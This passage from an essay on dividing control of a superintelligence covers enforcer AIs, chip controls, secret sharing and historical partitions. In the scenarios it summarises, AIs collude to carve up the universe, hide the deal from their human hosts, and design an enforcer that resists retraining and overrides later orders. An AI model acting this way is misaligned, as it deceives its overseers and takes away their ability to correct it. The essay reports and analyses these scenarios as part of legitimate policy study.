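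The commanders could also collude. A commenter on the AI 2040 plan argues that any plan to spread power can be altered slightly to give the power to whoever carries it out, and that governments would always choose the altered version. A co-author replied that there are degrees of concentration, and that several governments sharing power, some of them real democracies, would be far better than one dictator. The reply is reasonable, but two faction leaders could still keep the peace by agreeing to send back each other's dissidents, which would leave their subjects with no rival to flee to.

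### Fighting between the stars

Distance might eventually make conquest very difficult. An invader has to carry everything it needs, while the defender has a star's whole energy supply. To stop from 99% of the speed of light, even a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light would still have to have about 13 kilograms of fuel on arrival for every kilogram it brought to a halt. At half the speed of light it would need less than one kilogram, but a defender ten light-years away could see the launch ten years before the fleet arrived.

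A faction spread over a thousand stars would also be hard to disarm in one strike. Some of its colonies would probably survive and could retaliate, as nuclear-armed submarines can, although the retaliation might take decades. And a defender about to lose could wreck whatever the invader had come for.

Destroying a distant colony is much easier than seizing it, because a projectile doesn't have to slow down. One kilogram at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 130 million tons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. A defender ten light-years away would see the launch only 37 days before impact. Habitats scattered around a star could dodge by constantly changing course, which a planet can't do. Such an attack would appeal to a faction that wanted to stop what its neighbours were doing, such as torturing simulated minds, but didn't want their territory.

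An attacker could also focus the output of a hundred stars on one, or send harmful software by radio to a colony that listened. A superintelligence may find weapons that nobody has thought of, and no defence would stop some of the disasters already hypothesized, such as vacuum decay.

Even if distance favours the defender, it can't help the factions at the start. Before any of them had a secure home elsewhere, they would all have to spend years or decades on one planet and in one solar system, within easy reach of each other's weapons. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, but more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

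## Whether an enforcer could hold all sides to the division

While the factions share one planet, distance can't protect them, and threats alone leave them exposed to false alarms and first strikes. Most plans for dividing a superintelligence therefore rely on a common enforcer, usually an AI that no faction commands alone. The enforcer would have to detect cheating early and be strong enough to stop it, and the factions would have to trust it to do nothing else.

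### Three AIs and the referee they build

AI Futures Project's scenario of competing AIs describes how such an enforcer might come about. By December 2027, three AIs matter. Elara-3 works for the United States, while Deep-2, which controls many of China's weapons, and Agent-4, which more than a dozen governments host, have their own goals. Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer Elara-3 a deal in which it can do what it likes with the Earth and the three divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50%, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would look after the other 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies.

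These terms favour the side that would probably lose a war. A few weeks earlier, Agent-4 and Deep-2 had estimated only a 10% chance of taking over the world. Elara-3 accepts because a war would kill many people and because, like the humans it serves, it prefers a small certain share to a gamble. That preference could hardly explain the decision by itself. If a faction valued space in proportion to the square root of the amount it held, it would accept a guaranteed quarter only if its chance of winning everything was 50% or less, and Elara-3's chance was probably much higher. Most of what Elara-3 gains must therefore be the safety of the Earth and its people.

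None of the three AIs expects the others to keep the deal once they can profit from breaking it, so they design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce it. The public hears only about an arms-control treaty, which Consensus-1 will also enforce. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their hosts nothing. Consensus-1 needs to run on most of the world's AI chips, so factories start making chips that can run nothing else. Making enough will take nearly a year.

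In the meantime, the governments rely on measures that inspectors can check by looking. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model on them. Companies ration their AI services and the economy suffers badly, though only 13% of the compute had been serving customers. The shutdown also makes hidden chips more valuable. Intelligence agencies hope undeclared chips make up less than 5% of the total, but a cheat with 5% would have about half as many chips as everyone else was running, with the high-speed cables still in place.

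By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI progress has replaced the ban. The division holds, but humanity permanently loses three quarters of space. The Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments lose everything, because the AIs they relied on had agreed to let the American side overthrow these governments. The scenario's author comments that the AIs were right to trust Consensus-1 because they had designed it, whereas many world leaders trusted it without understanding what it was for. Even the AIs weren't entirely sure they had built the deal into its goals.

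Consensus-1 first appeared in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which an American AI and a Chinese one make a similar bargain that gives the American AI most of space. This version of Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order and resists retraining. Inspectors don't have to find every chip, because once a large majority of the chips on both sides run the treaty AI, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. The two countries replace their chips in step, so neither can gain by backing out halfway.

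China's leaders again hear only a cover story. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether the White House could warn them by telling the truth while taking a lie detector test. They conclude that China wouldn't trust an American detector, and that China's own AI might have sabotaged a Chinese one.

Human factions that wanted an enforcer would need a way to check it for themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) states that nobody can give a model a particular goal by adjusting its weights, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. An enforcer trained this way might pass every test and still not be bound by the treaty.

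### A watchman on every probe

In August 2026 Forethought proposed an enforcer for a later stage, when factions send probes to other stars. It called the enforcer a "nightwatchman", after Nozick's term for a state that protects people and their property and does little else. One would travel with every probe, because messages between stars would take years. Forethought cites an observation that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the time a ship needed to sail from England to Australia.

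The nightwatchman would be a superintelligence with extensive powers inside its colony:

- It would stay strong enough to overpower everyone else there. This might require it to monitor heavy industry and vet every new superintelligence.
- It would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman, or in breach of rules against racing for territory.
- It would prevent anyone from seizing other people's property, endangering the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and it could audit computers to do so.
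- It could enforce contracts between star systems if both parties asked, which would solve Earl's problem of checking on Andy in Andromeda.
- It might collect taxes for public goods.

The colonists would govern themselves in everything the enforcer didn't cover. The enforcer could also be stricter about some rules than others. It might let a few people get away with not paying their taxes, but it would have to eliminate any chance of someone triggering vacuum decay.

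The first probe capable of winning a race for space would need a nightwatchman on board, because one sent later might never catch up, or might arrive to find a colony strong enough to defeat it. Slow probes and probes that couldn't reproduce themselves could travel without one.

Forethought wants these nightwatchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across every colony and all of time, is well below one. If people settled a billion star systems, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be much less than one in a billion. Nobody can build such a reliable system today, but Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software (code mathematically proven to meet its specification) might eventually make it possible.

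Legitimate authorities could send the nightwatchmen new rules, for instance if everyone voted for another prohibition or scientists discovered a new way to destroy the universe. Forethought expects few such discoveries after the probes leave, because physics should be far advanced by then. A rule adopted on Earth would take more than two million years to reach Andromeda. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages, so their rules could no longer change. The update system would also be a tempting target, because anyone who could forge a vote could give orders to the strongest AI in every colony.

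The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once people had settled every star system they could reach, and ideally once the galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to affect the rest. Forethought thinks most of the lives in the universe might come after that point, so only a small fraction would be lived under surveillance. But after the shutdown, nobody could stop a colony from torturing simulated minds.

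Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could provide strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules.

### Inspectors and off switches

The factions could start with tools that don't require another superintelligence. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted their agreement to prevent superintelligence, but its methods could also help to police a division. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked down AI chips, much as AI Futures Project's plan would, with help from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval.

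At first, inspectors would have continuous access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could report whether their owner was training a new model or only running an existing one, so fewer inspectors would need to visit. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft treaty of this kind, adds that gathering chips into declared sites makes them easier to switch off, or to destroy if a country keeps violating the treaty.

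These measures would be good at detecting a secret data centre but much worse at detecting a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues think that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI would weaken it. Factions that already had superintelligences would be making such advances constantly.

Chips could also enforce a deal directly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, AI Futures Project's plan would eventually put cryptographic software on AI chips that let either the United States or China halt them at any moment. This would give each side a veto without giving either command. Giving every faction a veto becomes riskier as the number of factions grows. If each of five factions had a 5% chance per year of halting the chips for a bad reason, the chance that at least one would do so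 in a given year is about 23%. Requiring two factions to halt the chips would lower that to about 2%, but a faction could then no longer stop the chips by itself if the other four were cheating it.

### A key in several pieces

Encryption can stop any one faction from running a model alone. The factions encrypt the weights, then divide the key using threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any group of holders that reaches an agreed size can rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

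Imagine that the key is the number 7, and that three factions want any two of them to be able to recover it. They choose a straight line that has a height of 7 at x = 0, such as

y = 7 + 3x

Each faction gets one point on the line. The first learns that the height is 10 at x = 1, the second that it is 13 at x = 2, and the third that it is 16 at x = 3. If the first and third factions combine their points, they can calculate that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so its height at x = 0 is 7. The first faction can't do this alone, because a line through its single point could have any height at x = 0. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, so that a single share gives no clues about that height. To require three holders, the factions use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

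The key is short, so the factions can easily split it among themselves while everyone keeps a copy of the encrypted file. Dividing the weights themselves is less secure. Five custodians could cut the file into ten equal pieces, one for each pair of custodians, and give each piece to the three custodians outside that pair. Any three would then have the whole file, while any two would be missing one piece. But those two would have 90% of the model and might be able to retrain the missing tenth.

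Sealed chips would make it harder for whoever runs the data centre to copy the key once the factions have combined their shares. Secure multiparty computation lets the factions run a model jointly without assembling it, but it is far slower than running the model normally.

Secret sharing also controls only who can start the system, not what it does afterwards. It may be more useful for protecting an enforcer's rules. A nightwatchman could refuse any amendment that lacked signatures from, say, four of five factions, so someone who stole one faction's share couldn't change the rules. The factions would still have to agree on who held the shares and how many signatures were enough, much as they would have to agree on who gets how many votes in a joint project.

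### The dispute over command returns

An enforcer that can defeat every faction is itself an undivided superintelligence. The factions have to agree on its orders, even though they divided the first, less powerful machine because they couldn't agree on what orders to give it.

Friedman finds the same difficulty in the AI Futures Project's plan. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits on capability and who inspects military sites. China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, and the United States would probably refuse both. China would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

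How serious this objection is depends on how strong the enforcer needs to be. Assume that strength is proportional to compute, that the stronger side wins, and that the factions divide whatever the enforcer doesn't have 60/40. If the enforcer has a fraction e of all compute, it can stop the larger faction with the smaller one's help when

e + 0.4(1 − e) > 0.6(1 − e)

which means that e has to be more than one sixth.

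| What the enforcer must be able to do | Share of all compute it needs |
|---|---|
| Stop the larger faction, with the smaller one's help | More than 17% |
| Stop the larger faction alone | More than 38% |
| Stop both factions together | More than 50% |

Consensus-1 and the nightwatchman both belong in the last row, and nobody could correct either by force if it went wrong. An enforcer with a fifth of the compute would be much less frightening. Its strength could be decisive against a faction that cheated, but the factions together could still overrule it. Enforcement still seems to me worth pursuing, since two hostile factions might accept an enforcer of that size even if neither would accept one too strong to overrule.

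A small enforcer couldn't stop the factions from jointly mistreating others, such as simulated minds. It would need a guaranteed share of new chips and discoveries to keep up with the factions, and the smaller faction would have to be willing to fight.

### How far a short rulebook helps

Supporters of a strong enforcer reply that the factions only have to agree on what it should prevent, not on what it should do with the universe. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies this idea to the Earth, describing a superintelligence that would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival systems that might overpower it. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the invasion would fail, and if that didn't work, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Questions such as whether to form a world government could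 wait until people had better advice.

This reply is right about many disputes. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists could disagree forever about wild nature and still both agree not to attack each other. The essay compares the task to writing the US Constitution, when the states disagreed about the slave trade and representation but preferred a wide range of compromises to having no union. But the compromise they reached protected the slave trade until 1808, and the states still went to war over slavery in 1861.

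A short rulebook doesn't help when the factions disagree about what counts as an attack. The essay acknowledges that China might join only if the rules made an exception for an invasion of Taiwan. One commenter asks what the AI should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a government began a genocide against a minority that then tried to secede. Another doubts that any major power would give up invasion as a last resort. Factions that had divided a superintelligence would have similar disputes, such as whether hiding a discovery they had promised to share was a serious enough breach for the enforcer to act.

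Banning war also changes every later negotiation. A commenter points out that countries now bargain knowing that war is possible, so if an enforcer rules it out, the outcome depends heavily on what happens when talks fail. On Earth, everyone could keep what they had, but that doesn't settle who gets unclaimed space. If nobody could settle it without an agreement, a faction that wanted it left empty could get its way by rejecting every offer. If each faction automatically got an equal part, the strongest might refuse to accept the enforcer. The factions would therefore have to agree on much of the division before they could switch on the AI meant to protect it.

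Rulebooks also tend to grow. Nearly everybody would support Forethought's rule against destroying the universe, and its rule on property could follow borders the factions had already agreed. But enforcing a rule against astronomical suffering requires deciding which computations can suffer, and factions may have separated because they disagreed about that. AI 2040's space plan accepts that superintelligences might need some time to work out the precise limits of its bans on slavery and torture. The night-watchman essay would also have its AI prevent extortion, early claims to space and permanent dictatorships. A commenter calls some of these additions poison pills that could defeat the whole proposal.

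Somebody would have to interpret even the clearest rules. The essay suggests using a court, or telling the AI to simulate a particular panel of people and follow whatever they would agree on. It also considers having the AI work out a fair bargain between the factions, in proportion to their strength. Factions that disagreed about the rules would probably disagree about the panel, and a weak faction would have good reason to reject a bargain based on strength.

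The essay suggests that if the United States and China couldn't trust a single system, each could build its own. The Chinese system would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else. But if the two systems disagreed about Taiwan, no higher authority could settle the dispute, and their owners would again rely on deterrence.

### A flaw in every copy

If every nightwatchman had the same design, one serious bug could affect every colony at once. Forethought suggests using several very different designs to enforce the same rules, but more designs make it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1% chance of losing control everywhere. Using ten independent designs means nearly a 10% chance of a flaw somewhere, though each flaw would affect only a tenth of the colonies.

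Ten designs are better if the danger is theft or cruelty, because most colonies would escape it, but worse if a single unguarded colony could destroy the universe.

The factions could instead put two designs in every colony and let either block a forbidden act. If the designs' flaws were independent, both would be flawed in only 0.01% of cases. They might not be independent, since the same AI could have helped to design both. Two systems would also be about twice as likely as one to block something harmless by mistake. The night-watchman essay describes a related arrangement in which one system decides what to do, a second checks that the decision is within the rules, and a third carries it out.

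### Rules chosen too early

The AIs in the first scenario settle the ownership of the universe in less than a month. To explain why such deals seem illegitimate, the night-watchman essay imagines that in 1700 England gave the other great powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way except the Earth. The governments would have been signing for people not yet born, and the other powers would have had no idea how much they were giving up.

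Forethought worries that a broad code could block moral progress if it were hard to change, and that bad actors might rewrite it if it were easy to change. The night-watchman essay would allow amendments, or even the AI's retirement, if the world's major powers all agreed. It would avoid naming the United States and China in the rules, since they might not be important in a hundred years. But requiring consensus lets any major power that benefits from a mistake in the rules veto its correction.

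A commenter on Forethought's proposal would rather hand out resources in stages and learn from experience. People would get ten times what they have now, then ten times as much again after seeing what went wrong, and so on for several more steps until they reached their full share of the Sun's energy. The factions could write the rules for distant colonies after seeing how people behaved with nearby wealth. This would delay settlement for every faction.

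### How much the enforcer would have to watch

An enforcer needs more surveillance when a rule can be broken with less equipment. Launching a fleet of fast probes takes heavy industry, so Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system. Making a dangerous virus might take only a small laboratory. A suffering mind might fit on a single computer, so a strict ban on creating one could require the enforcer to inspect private computing everywhere.

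Astral Codex Ten argues that critics exaggerate the surveillance needed to control chips. It compares AI Futures Project's rules to American controls on the sedative Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections, though most people don't notice them. It guesses that the rules would make the chip industry more annoying to work in than about 95% of American industries. The rules could exempt phones and laptops, because training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and laptops in the world. But the plan would also ban the training of new models with downloadable weights, and Astral Codex Ten admits that a government might adopt this ban and drop the measures meant to spread power.

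The comparison with Xanax is fair for an enforcer that only registers and counts chips, but less convincing for one that also reads what the chips compute, since it would have far more information about people than a pharmacy does. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such a system, because a government could also use tools for finding terrorists to find dissidents.

An AI inspector has one advantage over a human one. A commenter on the night-watchman essay suggests that after a search for biological weapons, the inspector's owners could erase everything it had learned except its official report. Another commenter replies that even if the searches were at first only for biological weapons, the people in charge would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

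## What past partitions and breakups show

Governments have divided countries, fleets and nuclear arsenals, and some of the people building AI have already split up and become rivals. Nobody has divided a superintelligence or built an enforcer to police the division, and none of these cases is a close match. Together, though, they give some idea of how often separated rivals fight again and which promises last.

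### Do separated enemies stop fighting?

The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann made the best-known case for separation in two articles in the 1990s. He argued that war between ethnic groups hardens people's loyalties until they can't trust a shared government to protect them. Where the groups live side by side, each fears that the other will strike first, so militias on each side drive out the other. He concluded that the fighting ends for good only once each group has a territory it can defend. Because separation usually means forcing people out of their homes, his article *When All Else Fails* (1998) recommends it only in the most extreme cases.

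In *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, Sambanis (2000) tested whether partition prevents war from returning, using 125 civil wars since 1944, of which 21 led to partition. He counted as partition any outcome in which borders changed and people moved, whether or not other countries recognised the result. War returned within two years, or never stopped, in 5 of the 21 partitions (24%) and 27 of the other 104 cases (26%). He also found no clear benefit after adjusting for the death toll, the way the war ended and other differences. But the estimates were very imprecise. Across all the wars, partition might have lowered the chance of peace by 18 percentage points or raised it by 33.

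Chapman and Roeder (2007) reached the opposite conclusion in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*. They set out to study only wars in which a group wanted its own state, and found 72 between 1945 and 2002. They also defined partition much more narrowly, requiring separate sovereign states that had diplomatic relations with at least one great power. Only seven cases qualified.

| Arrangement after the war | Violence resumed within two years |
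|---|---|
| Partition into recognised states | 14% |
| Separation without recognition, usually behind a ceasefire line | 50% |
| One government for everybody | 63% |
| Self-rule for the region inside the old state | 67% |

Chapman and Roeder argue that self-rule leaves the two sides disputing which government decides what, and gives the region's leaders officials, schools and money to use in the dispute. Full independence removes most of those decisions from dispute.

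Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2009), in *What's in a Line?*, then assembled data on 145 civil wars from 1945 to 1999. They included both recognised and unrecognised partitions, and used a strict list of 12 and a lenient list of 22. With neither list did partition make a return to war significantly less likely. They also repeated Chapman and Roeder's main calculation, got the same answer, and worked out which choices had produced it:

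- **What counts as failure.** Chapman and Roeder counted any renewed violence. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl counted only a return to civil war, the estimated effect of partition shrank by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.
- **Which wars belong in the sample.** By their reading, only 39 of the 72 wars were really about independence or self-rule. Among those 39, the effect was not significant either.
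- **When Croatia became a partition.** Croatia broke away from Yugoslavia in 1991 and then fought its own Serb minority until 1995. Chapman and Roeder date the partition to 1995, after which peace held. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl date it to 1991, after which war soon returned.

One country can matter this much because there are only seven cases. If violence resumed after one partition in seven, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 58%, which is still below the 63% for countries that kept one government. If Croatia is counted as a failure, violence resumed after two in seven, and the true rate could be as high as 71%. So the studies neither show that partition brings peace nor rule it out. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl call their evidence suggestive, and they point out that countries tend to split after unusually bloody wars, so they are hard to compare with other countries.

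Some of Kaufmann's reasoning applies well to a superintelligence. Two factions with chips in the same building have reason to fear each other, and moving chips causes far less suffering than moving families. But his remedy works because a militia can't easily reach people behind a defended border. Software attacks, drones and engineered viruses could cross that border. Carter Johnson's *Partitioning to Peace* (2008) argued that the outcome of a partition depends on how completely it separates the groups. Yet Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a bloody war over territory from 1998 to 2000, after their populations had separated completely.

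Separation also does little about leaders who want to fight. Sambanis objects that many civil wars start from leaders' greed rather than from fear, and a border doesn't reduce greed. *The paradox of ethnic partition*, a study of Bosnia and Kosovo, describes how dividing territory between armed groups gave public money to militia leaders who had reasons to keep the conflict going. A faction leader with a private superintelligence might likewise find a permanent enemy useful for staying in power.

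Chapman and Roeder's result on self-rule counts against dividing a shared machine by subject. A health faction and a defence faction arguing over a vaccine are in much the same position as a region and a capital arguing over schools. But this result is also fragile. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl looked only at separatist wars and counted only a return to civil war as failure, no case of self-rule failed.

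### One heir for the warheads, two for the ships

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were spread over four of the new countries. About 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Kazakhstan had about 1,400, and Belarus had 81 mobile missiles. The governments decided not to divide this arsenal. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up nuclear weapons, so Russia would be the only successor state to keep them.

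Ukraine then held out for better terms. It got fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. In the memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same assurances, and by the end of 1996 all the warheads in the three countries had gone to Russia.

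The Black Sea Fleet was easier to divide because Russia and Ukraine could count the ships and share them out, but they still argued about it for more than five years. The final 1997 agreements entitled each country to half, but Russia bought most of Ukraine's half and ended up with about 82% of the ships. Russia also leased the fleet's main base, Sevastopol, in Crimea, which belonged to Ukraine. The lease was for 20 years at about $98 million a year, which Ukraine used to pay off its debts for Russian gas. In 2010 Ukraine extended the lease to 2042 in return for cheaper gas.

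The settlement between Russia and Ukraine after the Soviet breakup looked like a success for a while. In 2007, Chapman and Roeder gave Crimea as an example of a territorial claim that loses support after a partition. But in 2014 Russia seized Crimea, partly with troops it already had at Sevastopol, and captured most of Ukraine's navy there. Ukraine asked for the consultations that the Budapest Memorandum provided for, and Russia did not attend. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, but no troops to fight.

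On one reading, Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, the only thing that could have protected it, in exchange for written promises. The political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted in 1993 that Russia would threaten a Ukraine without nuclear weapons and that Western promises wouldn't stop it. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to disarm, said in 2023 that he regretted it because he didn't think Russia would have attacked a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

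On the other reading, Ukraine never had a deterrent to give up. Moscow controlled the launch codes. Engineers in Ukraine might have found a way around them, but the long-range missiles had been built to hit the United States, and the warheads needed maintenance that Ukraine wasn't equipped to do. If Ukraine had tried to keep the weapons, it would have risked sanctions, isolation and perhaps a Russian attack before it got them working. Giving the arsenal to one successor state also left fewer sites for thieves to target, and Ukraine got almost twenty years of peace, along with aid it badly needed.

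Both readings seem partly right to me. Ukraine probably couldn't have kept a working arsenal in 1994 without intolerable sacrifices, but the promises it accepted instead depended on the signatories' willingness to keep them. Factions could also hold an asset without being able to use it. A faction with an encrypted copy of the weights but too few shares of the key would be in Ukraine's position, with a powerful system on its territory that it couldn't run. A faction with the key and enough chips could use its system on the first day.

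When former Soviet republics gave up the nuclear warheads on their territory, Russia could count them as they arrived. A superintelligence's weights are harder to account for because they are a file that can be copied. A faction that agreed to give up its weights could keep a hidden copy as insurance against betrayal, and its rivals, suspecting this, might never treat it as disarmed.

The division of the Black Sea Fleet between Russia and Ukraine is a closer parallel. Ships, like chips, are easy to count, and two sides can't both hold the same one. Dividing the fleet did not prevent the later war, and the lease on Sevastopol gave Russia, the stronger side, a foothold inside Ukraine. An agreement that divided chips fairly could create the same danger if it put one faction's data centres, guards and engineers on another's land.

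### Czechoslovakia's two-to-one split

Czechoslovakia split peacefully on 1 January 1993. The Czech leader Václav Klaus wanted fast market reforms, and the Slovak leader Vladimír Mečiar wanted slower ones and more power for Slovakia. In the summer of 1992 they agreed to separate. They held no referendum, and polls that year found that only a little over a third of people in either republic favoured a split.

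When Czechoslovakia split, land and buildings went to the country where they were located. The two governments divided most other federal assets, including much of the army's equipment, two to one, because there were about twice as many Czechs as Slovaks. The simple rule helped because neither side could easily argue for a different number.

The Czech Republic and Slovakia had less success with what they tried to keep in common. They planned to share a currency for at least six months, but people expected Slovak money to lose value and moved their savings into Czech banks, so the governments introduced separate currencies after less than six weeks. A dispute over gold and central-bank debts lasted until 2000. The Czechs also kept the federal flag, although a law passed before the split forbade either country to use it. But a customs union lasted until both countries joined the European Union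 in 2004, and neither ever threatened the other with force.

Sambanis leaves Czechoslovakia and other peaceful splits out of his data. He compares his method to a medical trial, in which only people who have been ill can show whether a treatment prevents a relapse. That is reasonable for studying how to end wars, but factions that commanded a superintelligence together might never have fought each other, in which case Bosnia would be a misleading guide. Chapman and Roeder also looked at countries founded between 1955 and 2002 that had no ethnic violence at the start. Of those created by partition, 20% later had an outbreak, compared with 22% of the others. Splitting up seems fairly safe for countries at peace.

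Even so, I doubt that many factions would separate as easily as the Czechs and Slovaks did. Neither country wanted much that belonged to the other. Few people disputed the border, and both countries hoped to join the same European institutions, which would have rejected a country that attacked its neighbour. Two factions with incompatible plans for the same galaxies would have much more to fight about. And although they could divide their chips two to one, they couldn't divide the weights that way.

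### Rivals who started at OpenAI

The closest case to a faction walking out is probably Elon Musk's departure from OpenAI. He helped found it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He later proposed taking control of it or merging it with his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board in February 2018. In 2023 he started a rival company, xAI.

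A second group left OpenAI around the end of 2020, including its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. They wanted a company that put more emphasis on safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had led the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, or the research showing how models improve as they get larger.

Neither Musk nor the Anthropic founders left OpenAI with a share of its AI systems. Musk had no stock to take because the nonprofit had none. The Anthropic founders couldn't take OpenAI's weights, code or chips, and trade-secret law covered its confidential methods. They took their knowledge and reputations, which were enough to attract investors, who paid for new chips. OpenAI had also published much of its early research.

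Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, owns Colossus 2. Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 in September 2026 as the largest operating AI data centre in the world.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 without the weights of its models, and released their first chatbot in March 2023, more than two years later. This suggests that a faction with skilled people, investors and a few years might not need the weights to become a serious rival. But leaving without them worked in 2020 because people still did the important thinking and nobody was very far ahead, and a group that left a superintelligence couldn't count on either of those conditions.

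The departures also increased competition, as critics of division would expect. People who worried about how OpenAI was developing AI left, and three companies were then racing to build it where there might have been one. Anthropic may have made its rivals more careful by example, or it may have made them hurry. It probably did some of both, but nobody can know how the last six years would have gone without it. The rivalry has at least stayed within the law. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, which is much better than sabotage, but companies go to court because governments are stronger than they are.

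### Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiate

Microsoft and OpenAI have spent years loosening their partnership by contract without ending it. Microsoft first invested in 2019 and supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models. In return it got rights to use the models and a share of the revenue. Many of these rights were due to end when OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a great deal of money depended on who could declare that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI might declare it too early.

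The companies revised the contract in October 2025. In the announcement from OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft, the main terms on models and research were these:

- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI.
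- Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declares AGI, its models have to stay below a limit on computing power, which the companies set well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.
- OpenAI may develop some products with other companies and buy computing power elsewhere without offering Microsoft the business first. It also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

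Microsoft had rights to the weights and architecture of the models that OpenAI sells, but Fortune reported that these rights didn't extend to the weights of models OpenAI regarded as research. A partner with such rights has a copy of the current system but no assurance of getting the next one. A faction whose quota lapses with the next model would have the same problem.

After OpenAI made a deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in the company, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that their contract still had the same definition of AGI and the same process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. They revised the contract again in April 2026.

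| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Most access for software developers only through Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud, though usually on Microsoft's first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel confirms AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

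OpenAI's announcement (2026) describes the payments as independent of its "technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, points out that they therefore no longer depend on AGI. Six months earlier, the companies had set up a panel to settle whether AGI had been reached, the most contentious question in their contract. Factions might likewise tie their clauses to a date everybody can agree on, such as the start of 2030, because a clause that applies "once the system is superintelligent" gives each side a reason to argue about whether it is.

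The two companies still need each other. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. Microsoft earned a further $10 billion from OpenAI in a single quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). After the 2025 revision, Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI. But Microsoft is preparing to need OpenAI less and has begun to build its own models, which Sweezy (2026) describes in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

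This is the best existing example of two parties with rights to the same advanced AI, and they have shared it without a disaster. But they had courts to enforce the contract, and neither could gain much by destroying the other. If one of them expected to have a superintelligence next year that could outwit every court, the contract would probably give the other much less protection.

### Copies, guarantors and dependence

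In all these cases, both sides survived the split and had to live with each other, but the cases differ in ways that matter more for a superintelligence.

| Case | Could both sides have a full copy? | Who stood behind the terms? | Did the sides still need each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warheads | No | Three governments, without promising to defend anyone | Yes, mainly for energy |
| Black Sea Fleet | No | Nobody outside | Yes, for the base and for gas |
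| Czechoslovakia | No | Nobody formally, but both wanted to join the EU | Yes, for trade |
| Departures from OpenAI | Only of what people knew | Courts | Hardly at all |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes, of the models on sale | Courts | Yes, for money and computing power |

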